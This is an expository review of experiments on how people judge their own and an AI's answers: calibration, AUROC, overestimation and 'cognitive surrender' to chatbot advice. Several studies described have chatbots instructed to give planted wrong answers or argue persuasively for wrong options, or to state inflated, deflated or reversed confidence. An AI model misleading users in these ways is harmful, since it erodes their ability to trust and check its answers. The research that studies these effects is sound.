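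Suppose Tom does a two-option task alone and gets 69% right, which gives him a *d*′ of 1. His meta-*d*′ is 0.8, so his ratio is also 0.8. With an AI's help, his accuracy rises to 84% and the *d*′ of his submitted answers rises to 2. If his ratings still yield a meta-*d*′ of 0.8, his ratio falls to 0.4. The ratio halves only because the AI is better at the task than Tom is, but the drop could look like a loss of self-knowledge.

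The ratio can also rise for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. If the AI displays its own confidence and Tom copies the figure, his ratings will separate right from wrong as well as the AI's do. The ratio can also rise if Tom answers alone but sees the AI's answer before rating his own. He would then lower his rating whenever an accurate AI disagreed with him, using evidence he did not have when he answered. *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback* gives information used after the initial choice as one reason the ratio can exceed 1.

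Researchers can still use meta-*d*′ for answers that people gave and rated before they saw the AI's output, if there are enough of them. For answers people took from the AI, AUROC is still meaningful but needs a different label, because it measures how well a person's confidence separates the AI's right outputs from its wrong ones. A person can get a good value without checking those outputs. Ines, for example, reaches 0.75 by going only by the kind of question.

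### The law-school admission experiments

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) collected both per-item ratings and estimates of the total score from people using ChatGPT. The figures here come from their preprint, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, which *Computers in Human Behavior* published in October 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.

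Participants solved 20 multiple-choice reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send it at least one message before answering. After each answer, they marked their confidence on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end they estimated how many of the 20 they had got right.

All 246 participants in Study 1 used ChatGPT. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI for a study that Jansen and colleagues published in 2021. In Study 2, 245 participants used ChatGPT and a comparison group of 207 worked alone. The researchers offered both groups a bonus for accurately estimating their score, in case people in Study 1 hadn't tried to judge themselves well.

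| | Study 1, with ChatGPT | Study 2, with ChatGPT | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Average estimate of own score | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Average confidence when right | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Average AUROC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

(The score of 9.71 may be slightly too high. The preprint also divides this group into people who had taken the exam before and people who had not, and gives averages of 9.50 and 9.52 for them.)

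ChatGPT clearly helped the people in Study 1, who averaged about three and a half points more than Jansen and colleagues' participants, whose average was 9.45. But ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 runs, so the people in Study 1 would have done slightly better by copying its answers every time.

In Study 2, people overestimated their scores by nearly four points both with and without ChatGPT. This result does not support the causal claim in the title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

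The idea that ChatGPT makes overestimation worse came from Study 1, which compared ChatGPT users with Jansen and colleagues' earlier participants. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one parameter for the tendency to overestimate, which was 0.45 for the ChatGPT users and 0.23 for the earlier participants. In Study 2, where both groups worked under the same conditions, it was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

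Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample made the second comparison less precise. That may be part of the explanation, but the difference also changed direction, and they acknowledge that the unaided group in Study 2 overestimated slightly more. A historical group can differ from a new one in who took part, when, and what the researchers asked. Here the wording also differed, since only the ChatGPT users' question began with "Using the AI".

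In every group, the per-item ratings were only weakly informative about whether an answer was right. On average, people were three to six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. An AUROC of 0.62 means that, for a typical participant, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time. In Study 1, the ratings of 36 of the 246 participants separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. ChatGPT use doesn't explain this weakness, because the unaided group's ratings were no more informative than those of the ChatGPT users.

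Equal AUROCs don't rule out a loss. The ChatGPT users were right more often, and AUROC usually rises with accuracy, so perhaps theirs should have been higher. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′ is meant to correct for differences in accuracy, but it wouldn't help here because each person had only 20 problems, the problems had more than two options, and much of the accuracy came from ChatGPT.

The bonus in Study 2 rewarded accurate estimates of the total, so it gave people no direct reason to rate each item carefully. If we read the slider's values as percentages, despite its verbal labels, the average confidence rating in Study 2 exceeded accuracy by about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 points without it. On this measure too, the AI did not make overconfidence worse.

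Fernandes and colleagues also gave the ChatGPT users a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy. People who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.20 in Study 2. In Study 2 their confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well (a correlation of −0.21 with AUROC), but there was no reliable relationship in Study 1. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the press release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Correlations of this size account for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people, and they do not show that learning about AI causes overestimation. People rated their own literacy, so those who think highly of themselves may have rated both their literacy and their scores highly.

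The studies also drew attention because the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, seemed to disappear. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, reports that low and high performers using ChatGPT inflated their scores by similar amounts. But in the preprint's figures for Study 1, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring by 1.7. The effect that disappeared was a narrower one in the statistical model, in which weak performers' estimates are also less informed by their own skill. Its disappearance is hard to interpret because ChatGPT supplied so many of the answers that a person's score was no longer a good measure of their skill.

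Participants may have overestimated their scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT. After Study 1, they guessed on average that it would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems on its own, about four more than it did, though the spread of the guesses shows that some people entered impossible numbers above 20. Of the 246 participants, 145 described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. They scored 13.0 on average and estimated that they had scored 16.8. Someone who copies every answer from a system she believes gets 17 right should expect to score 17 herself, so her mistake is about the system's accuracy rather than her own reasoning.

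## What people base their confidence on when an AI has helped

Someone who copies every answer from a chatbot can still be more confident in some answers than in others, perhaps because she knows the subject, finds the question easy, or is impressed by the explanation. Psychologists use the term "cues" for the things people base a judgement on. A cue is informative about whether an answer is correct only if it tends to differ between items the AI got right and items it got wrong. People also use uninformative cues, which can raise their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

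### One's own knowledge

Knowledge of the subject is the best basis for a confidence rating, because it gives a person something to compare the AI's answer with. If Tom remembers that the Eiffel Tower opened for the World's Fair of 1889, he has good reason to give the chatbot's answer of 1889 a high rating.

Often, though, people ask an AI because they don't know the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Each participant read 40 questions with the AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The 200 people who got multiple-choice questions then picked an answer themselves. The AI was right on only about half of the multiple-choice questions, because the researchers had deliberately included many on which the models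 were unsure.

Participants picked the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have scored slightly higher by always accepting its answer. They still had some ability to spot wrong answers, since the overall figures imply that the AI was right about 52% of the time when they accepted its answer, compared with 39% when they rejected it. Their own picks also beat chance, as a random pick among the other three options would have been right only about 20% of the time.

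People can also mistake outside help for their own knowledge. In *Harder Than You Think*, eight experiments with 2,440 people, outside help made people overconfident. They judged themselves more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to actively choose to get it. Chatbots usually answer immediately, which leaves people little time to find out what they would have known without help.

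### Agreement with the AI

If a person has already answered, she can compare her answer with the AI's. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct if she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a student working alone would get 60 of 100 two-option questions right, and a chatbot gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 48 questions and both wrong on 8, so they agree on 56. The shared answer is right on 86% of those. When they disagree, the chatbot is right 73% of the time. The student should therefore be surer of the chatbot's answer when it matches her own.

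Now suppose that she gives the same wrong answer as the chatbot on all 20 of its errors, and is also wrong on 20 of the questions it gets right. They agree on 80 questions, but the shared answer is right on only 60 of them, or 75%. On the 20 questions where they disagree, the chatbot is always right. Agreement is now a reason to be slightly less confident than the chatbot's overall record would suggest. The puzzle about the machines could work this way, since both may answer "100 minutes".

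### How hard the question seems

How hard a question seems to people helps predict whether the AI will get it right if the AI also makes more errors on the questions people find hard. Ines used a version of this cue when she rated the chatbot lower on puzzles than on sums. The cue fails when the AI's weaknesses differ from people's.

People seem to give difficulty less weight when they judge a machine's confidence than when they judge a person's. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched others make decisions. In the first, 113 people watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and guessed from 0 to 100 how confident each was. The researchers generated both agents' behaviour in the same way. Participants attributed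 more confidence when the pattern was easier to see, but each step in visibility added 0.78 points for the person and 0.43 for the robot.

Participants also took fast responses as a sign of confidence, especially when the robot gave them. People often do respond faster when they are confident, but a chatbot's speed may depend more on the length of its answer or the load on its servers.

### Belief in the AI's general accuracy

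A belief about the AI's overall record, such as Nora's 80%, raises or lowers all of a person's confidence ratings alike, so it cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, the robot got an average confidence rating of 54 and the person got 46. The gap was 12 points in a second experiment, where both agents responded quickly and evenly, like machines. It was 9 points when the researchers removed the pictures and called the robot a "computer algorithm", and 4 points when the agents judged which of two countries had the larger population. There was no reliable difference overall when the agents named the emotion on a face.

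This pattern suggests that people expect machines to be better at some tasks than at others. To test whether such beliefs affect attributed confidence, Colombatto and Fleming had 57 people watch two algorithms make choices and showed them whether each choice was right. One algorithm was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both then made further choices with 65% accuracy, but participants were not told which were right. Participants attributed an average confidence of about 59 to the algorithm that had been more accurate and about 55 to the other. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect attributed confidence, but a 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a gap of less than four points, about half the gap between the robot and the person. Either people expected a much larger difference in accuracy between robots and people, or they had other reasons to think a robot would be confident.

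An observer can think a robot is sure but wrong, so guessing how confident it is differs from judging whether its answer is right. But participants also rated the robot as more competent and trustworthy than the person. Colombatto and Fleming report that in another experiment, people changed their answers more often after advice from an algorithm than after advice from a person. Shaw and Nave found that access to an AI raised people's confidence in their answers.

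### The AI's stated confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Users normally see only the text. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did less well, with average AUROCs of about 0.6, which means they missed much of the information in the models' internal confidence.

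In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Participants gave higher ratings when the wording was more confident. To simulate an AI whose wording matches its internal confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the two agreed. These ratings were better calibrated than those for ordinary explanations and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help people find a better one.

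People may also be able to learn what an AI's stated confidence is worth. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence, and judged whether it was correct. In fact the numbers of dots were equal, so looking at them was no help. Participants could learn only from the feedback after each trial. The AI was right half the time, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each of four groups:

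| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Inflated | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Deflated | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct almost completely for inflated and deflated confidence, but reversed confidence was harder. Participants shown reversed confidence began by scoring below chance because they took the figures at face value. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of them still scored 60% or less, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

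Li and Steyvers also fitted a model of how participants interpreted the figures. If the AI states confidence *c* and the participant thinks its chance of being right is *v*, the model assumes that

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c*/(1 − *c*)].

The number *b* is baseline trust, which raises or lowers *v* regardless of the AI's stated confidence. The number *w* is sensitivity to that confidence. If *w* is zero, the participant ignores the stated confidence, and if *w* is negative, she treats high confidence as a bad sign.

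After each trial, the participant learns whether the AI was right (*g* = 1) or wrong (*g* = 0) and adjusts both numbers in proportion to her error, *g* − *v*. The change in *w* is also proportional to log[*c*/(1 − *c*)], which is positive when *c* is above 50% and negative when it is below. So a wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers *w*, but one given with 10% confidence raises it, because the low confidence was a useful warning.

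People's accuracy improved, and the model suggests how their interpretation of the AI's stated confidence changed. At the start, they treated a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right. By the end, people with the inflated AI treated it as a chance of about 13%, and people with the deflated AI treated it as about 92%. In the reversed group, those who failed to learn ended with a *w* close to zero, so they had stopped believing the stated confidence but had not worked out that it was backwards. By the model's estimates, they also adjusted *w* much more slowly than successful learners, but this does little to explain their failure, since Li and Steyvers had identified them by their poor scores.

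Learning was easier here than it would be with a real chatbot, because participants got immediate feedback every time and the AI's stated confidence separated right outputs from wrong ones almost perfectly. Li and Steyvers's parameters imply an AUROC of about 0.99, compared with about 0.75 for the internal confidence of the language models above. Most participants became good at telling right outputs from wrong ones even though the task gave them no way to check any, so a good score is little evidence that someone checks outputs.

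Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied what happens when an AI's stated confidence is helpful on some questions and misleading on others. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with high, medium or low stated confidence and could revise their answer. The advice was right on 10 puzzles. Its stated confidence matched its correctness on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

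Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between the first and final answers when the AI stated high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, but by only 2 points when its stated confidence was misleading. People were more likely to accept wrong advice when the AI stated high confidence, and to reject right advice when it stated low confidence. Unlike the participants in the dots experiment, they had no consistent rule to learn, because the stated confidence was misleading on nearly as many puzzles as it was helpful. Fregosi and colleagues call the eight helpful cases "calibrated", but a single answer cannot show whether an AI is calibrated, just as one confident error could not show that Cau and Spano's participants were overconfident.

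A consistent bias in an AI's stated confidence can also be hard to notice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Without feedback, only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident one recognised the bias.

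In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants how the AI's confidence was miscalibrated and gave them feedback. About three-quarters then recognised the bias, but they also trusted the AI's answers less. With the overconfident AI, they accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice. With the underconfident AI, the lower trust was unwarranted, since its answers were better than its stated confidence implied. In the dots experiment, by contrast, participants in the deflated-confidence group had learned to trust the AI more. Perhaps people take "unconfident" as a warning about the AI's ability, but learn from repeated experience which way to correct.

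An AI's stated confidence may also affect how people rate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and feedback only partly reduced it. So in a two-step design, where people rate their own answer before seeing the AI's output, that rating may still reflect the AI's confidence on earlier questions.

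### The length of the explanation

An explanation can help someone judge an answer if she can follow the reasoning and find a mistake in it. This is separate from the explanation's length. In further experiments with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied both length and wording. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

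People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROCs were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. The data were about four times as likely if the true averages were equal as if they differed. Both AUROCs are slightly lower than those for ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the phrases without regard to correctness, and the phrases shifted people's confidence.

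The researchers also chose the lengths, so length carried no information in this experiment. In ordinary use, length might be informative if a model writes more when it has better grounds for an answer, or misleading if it pads its weak answers. The participants mostly lacked expert knowledge, so a specialist might have got more from the longer text.

### Visible reasoning

Some AI systems show a reasoning trace, a text that sets out steps towards the answer. These steps may not match how the model reached it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether traces help people judge their own answers. The researchers gave 559 people ten law-school admission problems and an AI that was right on five of them. One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw a full trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace with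 the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Average estimate of own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, in points | 18.9 | 26.5 | 22.2 |
| Average AUROC | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Average Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Contrary to Fernandes and colleagues' prediction, summaries did not make people's estimates of their scores more accurate, but they did raise average trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale. All three groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every answer 50% confidence.

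People who saw full traces overestimated themselves most. Their estimates were no higher than those of people who saw only the answer, but their scores were lower. Average confidence in their answers was also about the same, at 81% in both groups. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that full traces weakened people's metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. However, the AUROCs did not differ reliably, and the worse Brier score came mainly from greater overconfidence.

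Another weakness of the comparison is that the full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, while the other two groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which both models gave equally good answers, but the text around those answers may have differed in quality as well as length. The button that hid the answer may also have changed how people worked. The finding that summaries raised trust without raising scores is more secure, because the summary and answer-only groups used the same model.

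Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake pleasant, easily read text for good performance. In their analysis, the link between traces and overestimation was mediated by how appealing people found the system rather than how much they trusted it. But people rated its appeal after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have liked it more for that reason.

### Handing over part of the decision

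People can also hand over different parts of a decision, which changes how much of the work they see. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, gave participants diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgement. Those who worked without support had the best match between confidence and accuracy. Those who handed over the judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

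One possible reason is that someone who still has to remember the details of a case feels involved in a decision the AI made for her. If the AI also keeps track of the details, she may have too little left to do to feel confident. Whatever the reason, Cheatle and Banks' results show that AI help does not always raise confidence. An underconfident user may doubt the AI's right answers as much as its wrong ones, so low confidence is no better evidence than high confidence that the user checked the answers.

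### When a rating reflects the AI's manner or reputation

Suppose a participant reports 90% confidence in a wrong answer from the AI. She may have checked the answer and missed the mistake. Or she may think the AI is nearly always right, have repeated the AI's stated confidence of 90%, or have liked its long explanation. Her rating reflects her own check only in the first case.

Researchers can measure some of these influences by changing a cue while keeping the answer the same. For example, they could give half the participants a short explanation and the other half a longer one that adds nothing useful. If confidence ratings are ten points higher with the longer explanation, for both right and wrong answers, the difference comes from how the AI presented the answer. Researchers could measure the effect of the AI's reputation similarly, by changing what participants believe about its past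 accuracy. But a participant whose ratings don't change with either cue may still be relying on how hard the question seems, or on whether the AI agreed with her.

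## Confidence when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A researcher can keep the question and the style of the reply the same and change only whether the AI's answer is right. If people are less confident when the answer is wrong, something about the answer itself must have made them doubt it.

### Randomising whether the AI is right

An AI often makes its errors on hard items, which people are less sure about anyway. So if people using an ordinary chatbot are less confident on the items it got wrong than on the items it got right, that alone doesn't show calibrated trust.

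Suppose a chatbot gets 45 of 50 easy questions right and 25 of 50 hard ones. A user who never reads its answers closely rates her confidence in them at 90% for every easy question and 60% for every hard one. Her ratings average 79% on the 70 questions the chatbot got right and 65% on the 30 it got wrong. The 14-point gap looks like an ability to spot errors, although she responded only to the difficulty of the questions. Some of the modest ability to spot wrong answers that Steyvers and colleagues found may have come from users responding to difficulty in this way.

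Random assignment removes the problem. For each participant and question, a computer randomly chooses whether the AI gives a right or wrong answer, so hard questions are equally likely to end up in either set. The same user's ratings would then average about 75% in both sets. Nora, who rates everything at 80%, would also show no difference. Ines would show none because the kind of question no longer predicts whether the AI is right. Ruth, who works through each answer, would be less confident in the wrong ones.

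Confidence ratings are harder to interpret when people rate their own final answer rather than the AI's. If Ruth spots an AI error, works out the right answer and submits it with 95% confidence, her confidence in her final answers can be as high on AI-wrong items as on AI-right ones. Equal confidence in final answers can mean that people noticed none of the errors or that they noticed and corrected all of them. Accuracy on the AI-wrong items helps to distinguish the two cases. Asking people to rate the AI's own answer avoids the ambiguity.

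The comparison also requires enough cases where the AI's advice is correct. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI access were far more confident, but the advice was usually wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether correct advice would have made them even more confident.

### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave randomised the AI's correctness in three experiments on cognitive surrender, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They think surrender is most likely when the answer is fluent and confident, and they expect its signs to include few overrides and high confidence even in wrong answers. They add that surrender is not always irrational, since the AI may be better at the task. Their paper is a January 2026 preprint, and Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender,"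 study finds*, still described it as a Wharton School research paper at the end of April.

Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. (The puzzle about the 100 machines is a version of one from the original test.) They typed their answers, so they could give any number. Most had a chat window running GPT-4o, which they could use freely or ignore. When someone asked about the puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

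In Study 1, 121 people worked without the chat and 238 had access to it:

| | No chat | AI-right puzzles | AI-wrong puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Puzzles on which people used the chat | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| How often they followed the AI after using it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

The chat raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its advice was right and lowered it by 14 points when its advice was wrong. People overrode wrong advice more often than right advice, so they could somewhat tell the two apart, but they still followed wrong advice about four times out of five.

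Participants in Study 1 rated their confidence only once, after the last puzzle. The average rating was 77.0 out of 100 with the chat and 65.3 without it. People with the chat got about 51% of the puzzles right. If we read the ratings as percentages, they were overconfident by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people without the chat. Roughly half of the extra confidence matched a gain in accuracy.

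The number of wrong answers the AI was set to give made little difference to this rating. Each additional wrong answer from the AI lowered confidence by an estimated 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. Each also lowered a person's expected score by about 5.6 points, because accuracy on one puzzle in seven fell by nearly 40 points.

Some of the 485 participants in Study 2 had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but a large gap remained between the puzzles the AI got right and those it got wrong.

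### Ratings on each puzzle

Study 3 collected the per-item ratings that the first two studies lacked. Its 450 online participants worked on six puzzles with the chat and one without it, which came at a random point. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For each correct answer, 238 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery. This group also learned whether each answer was right after rating their confidence in it. The other 212 received neither incentives nor feedback.

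Confidence averaged 82.2 on puzzles with the chat available and 77.5 without it. Accuracy was about 56% with the chat and 53% without it, so people were overconfident by an average of about 26 points with the chat and 25 without it. Most of the increase in confidence in this study matched the increase in accuracy, although Shaw and Nave conclude that access to the AI inflates confidence.

People answered 74.4% of puzzles correctly when the AI was right and only 37.7% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.68). Based on the statistics Shaw and Nave report, a difference in confidence of more than about three points in either direction is unlikely, so this result is not simply due to an imprecise estimate. People's confidence exceeded their accuracy by roughly 8 points when the AI was right and 44 points when it was wrong.

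Even so, the ratings carried some information. Each extra ten points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, after Shaw and Nave controlled for whether the AI was right and whether people had incentives and feedback. This may seem to contradict the previous result, but the two concern different comparisons. An invented example with 100 puzzles of each kind shows how both can hold:

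| | Correct when rated 90 | Correct when rated 70 | Correct overall | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right puzzles | 39 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 74% | 80 |
| AI-wrong puzzles | 22 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 39% | 80 |

People's average confidence was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. In both cases, people were correct more often when they were more confident, and the odds of a correct answer rose by about 23% for every ten-point increase in confidence.

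This pattern could arise without anyone checking the AI. Some puzzles may be easier than others. Shaw and Nave also do not report controlling for each person's average confidence, so the 22% may partly reflect differences between people. The relationship is also weak, since perfect calibration would raise the odds by about 50% or more per ten points.

Incentives and feedback changed what people did much more than how confident they were. Among people who used the chat, they raised the rate of overriding wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3% and the rate of following right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. Confidence did not change reliably and, if anything, was slightly lower (p = 0.066). Average confidence alone would not have shown that people had become much more selective in using the AI.

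This is less surprising when people rate their confidence in their final answers. Someone who used to submit the AI's wrong answer with 85% confidence may now submit her own right answer with the same confidence, which is much better justified.

### Averages that mix different cases

Confidence was equal on AI-right and AI-wrong puzzles, but this finding covers every puzzle on which the chat was available, including those on which people never used it. On those puzzles, "AI-wrong" means only that the chatbot would have given a wrong answer, so people had not seen the error and could not have doubted it.

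In the first two studies, people used the chat on just over half of the puzzles. If they did the same in Study 3, any difference in confidence among people who saw the AI's answer could be about twice the pooled difference, or up to about six points. That would still be much smaller than the difference in accuracy.

Shaw and Nave report accuracy separately for frequent and infrequent chat users, but the paper's main text doesn't break down confidence this way. In Study 3, without incentives or feedback, people who used the chat at most once solved 47.6% of the puzzles where the AI was right and 41.9% of those where it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. People who used it at least twice solved 77.2% and 26.8%, respectively.

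Averaging the confidence of people who followed the AI with that of people who overrode it can hide doubt in another way. Suppose everyone who sees a right answer follows it, with an average confidence of 82%. When the answer is wrong, 70% of people follow it with an average confidence of 77%, and the other 30% override it with an average confidence of 94% in their own answers. The overall average is again 82%, although the people who followed the AI were five points less confident when it was wrong.

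Splitting the ratings by whether people followed the AI would reveal this, but the comparison would no longer be random. People who notice an error tend to override the AI, so those who follow wrong advice are disproportionately people who missed the error. Their confidence may be high even if many other people doubted the answer. Splitting by whether people used the chat is safer, because they decided to use it before they could know whether its answer was right.

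Researchers could avoid most of these difficulties by asking everyone who sees the AI's answer to rate it before choosing their own. This would collect ratings from both the people who go on to follow the AI and those who override it, although asking for a rating might prompt some people to check the answer.

### Planted errors that people already make

The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones many people give without help, so some of those who followed it would have given the same answer anyway. The 79.8% follow rate on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong therefore overstates its influence.

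The AI did mislead some people, because accuracy on AI-wrong puzzles fell below that of people working alone. In Study 1 it fell by 14.3 points across all AI-wrong puzzles, but people used the chat on only 52.8% of them. If having the chat available made no difference when people didn't use it, accuracy must have fallen by roughly 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528) on the puzzles where they did.

People followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they got from the chatbot. In about 27 of those cases, they would probably have been right without it. In the other 53, they would have been wrong anyway, often with the same answer. The calculation leaves out the few people who may have reached the right answer because the chatbot's wrong one made them think harder.

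The tempting errors may also explain why confidence was equal on the two kinds of puzzle. If people grow more confident when the AI agrees with them, and about half start with the tempting answer, wrong advice will reassure about as many people as right advice. A planted error that few people would make on their own, such as "7 minutes" for the machine puzzle, might have raised more doubt. Shaw and Nave could not test this because they did not collect people's answers before the chat.

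Shaw and Nave also use follow and override rates to measure cognitive surrender. They look at cases where people used the chat and its answer was wrong, and count following that answer as surrender and overriding it with the correct one as cognitive offloading. Across the three studies, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

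Neither label fits its measure well. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation but missed the mistake would count as surrendering, and someone who rejected its answer and solved the puzzle herself would count as offloading her reasoning.

People were more accurate on puzzles where the AI was right than on puzzles where it was wrong, and Shaw and Nave call this gap the behavioural signature of surrender. The gap shows that the AI influenced people's answers, but someone like Nora, who follows an AI because of its good record, would show it too.

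### When people have already committed to an answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) collected people's answers and confidence ratings before showing them any advice. In the first two experiments, 251 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The students answered those five questions again and rated their confidence again. They got feedback after each conversation in Experiment 1 but not in Experiment 2.

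For the last conversation, the researchers chose at random whether to use a question the student had got right or one she had got wrong, then picked the question from that set she was least sure about. The AI always argued for the option she had not chosen, so it argued for the correct answer about half the time.

In Experiment 1, the AI persuaded students 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. Their confidence moved towards its answer by 29 points when it was right and 37 points when it was wrong, on a scale where a move from certainty in one option to certainty in the other is 100 points. Neither difference was reliable, and there were no reliable differences in Experiment 2 either. In Experiment 1, students' average confidence on these questions rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

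The result was different in the first conversation, which was about a question on which the student had been very confident and came before the AI had a track record. Across the two experiments combined, the AI persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Students' confidence moved about 24 points further towards the AI's answer when it was right. This analysis was exploratory, and in Experiment 1 alone the difference in persuasion could have been due to chance.

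The likely explanation is that confident students knew enough about the question to notice a bad argument. But the AI could argue for a wrong answer only when the student had started with the right one, so another possible explanation is that students hold confident right answers more firmly than confident wrong ones, whatever the AI says.

A third experiment offers some evidence against this. In part of it, the AI gave only its answer, with no argument or conversation, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage for the truth. If students simply held right answers more firmly, the advantage should have appeared there too. But the AI's bare answers changed few minds, which left less room for a difference.

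Shaw and Nave's result may therefore not hold for every kind of question. The average confidence they report includes both people who could have solved a puzzle and people who had no idea how. A rating taken before the chat would let researchers compare items the AI got right with items it got wrong separately for each group.

### Feedback as a test of deference

Shaw and Nave argue that the feedback in Study 3 helps to distinguish deference from surrender. By deference they mean a rule of thumb of following the AI, based mainly on how accurate it seems. People who follow for that reason should do so less once feedback shows them the AI's mistakes. Surrender should be harder to shift, because it does not depend on such a judgement. (Deference in this sense is closer to Nora's trust in the AI's record than to heuristic deference.)

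With incentives and feedback, people still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers the chat gave them. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that surrender became less common but persisted, although it is a separate question whether people were unreasonable to keep following the AI.

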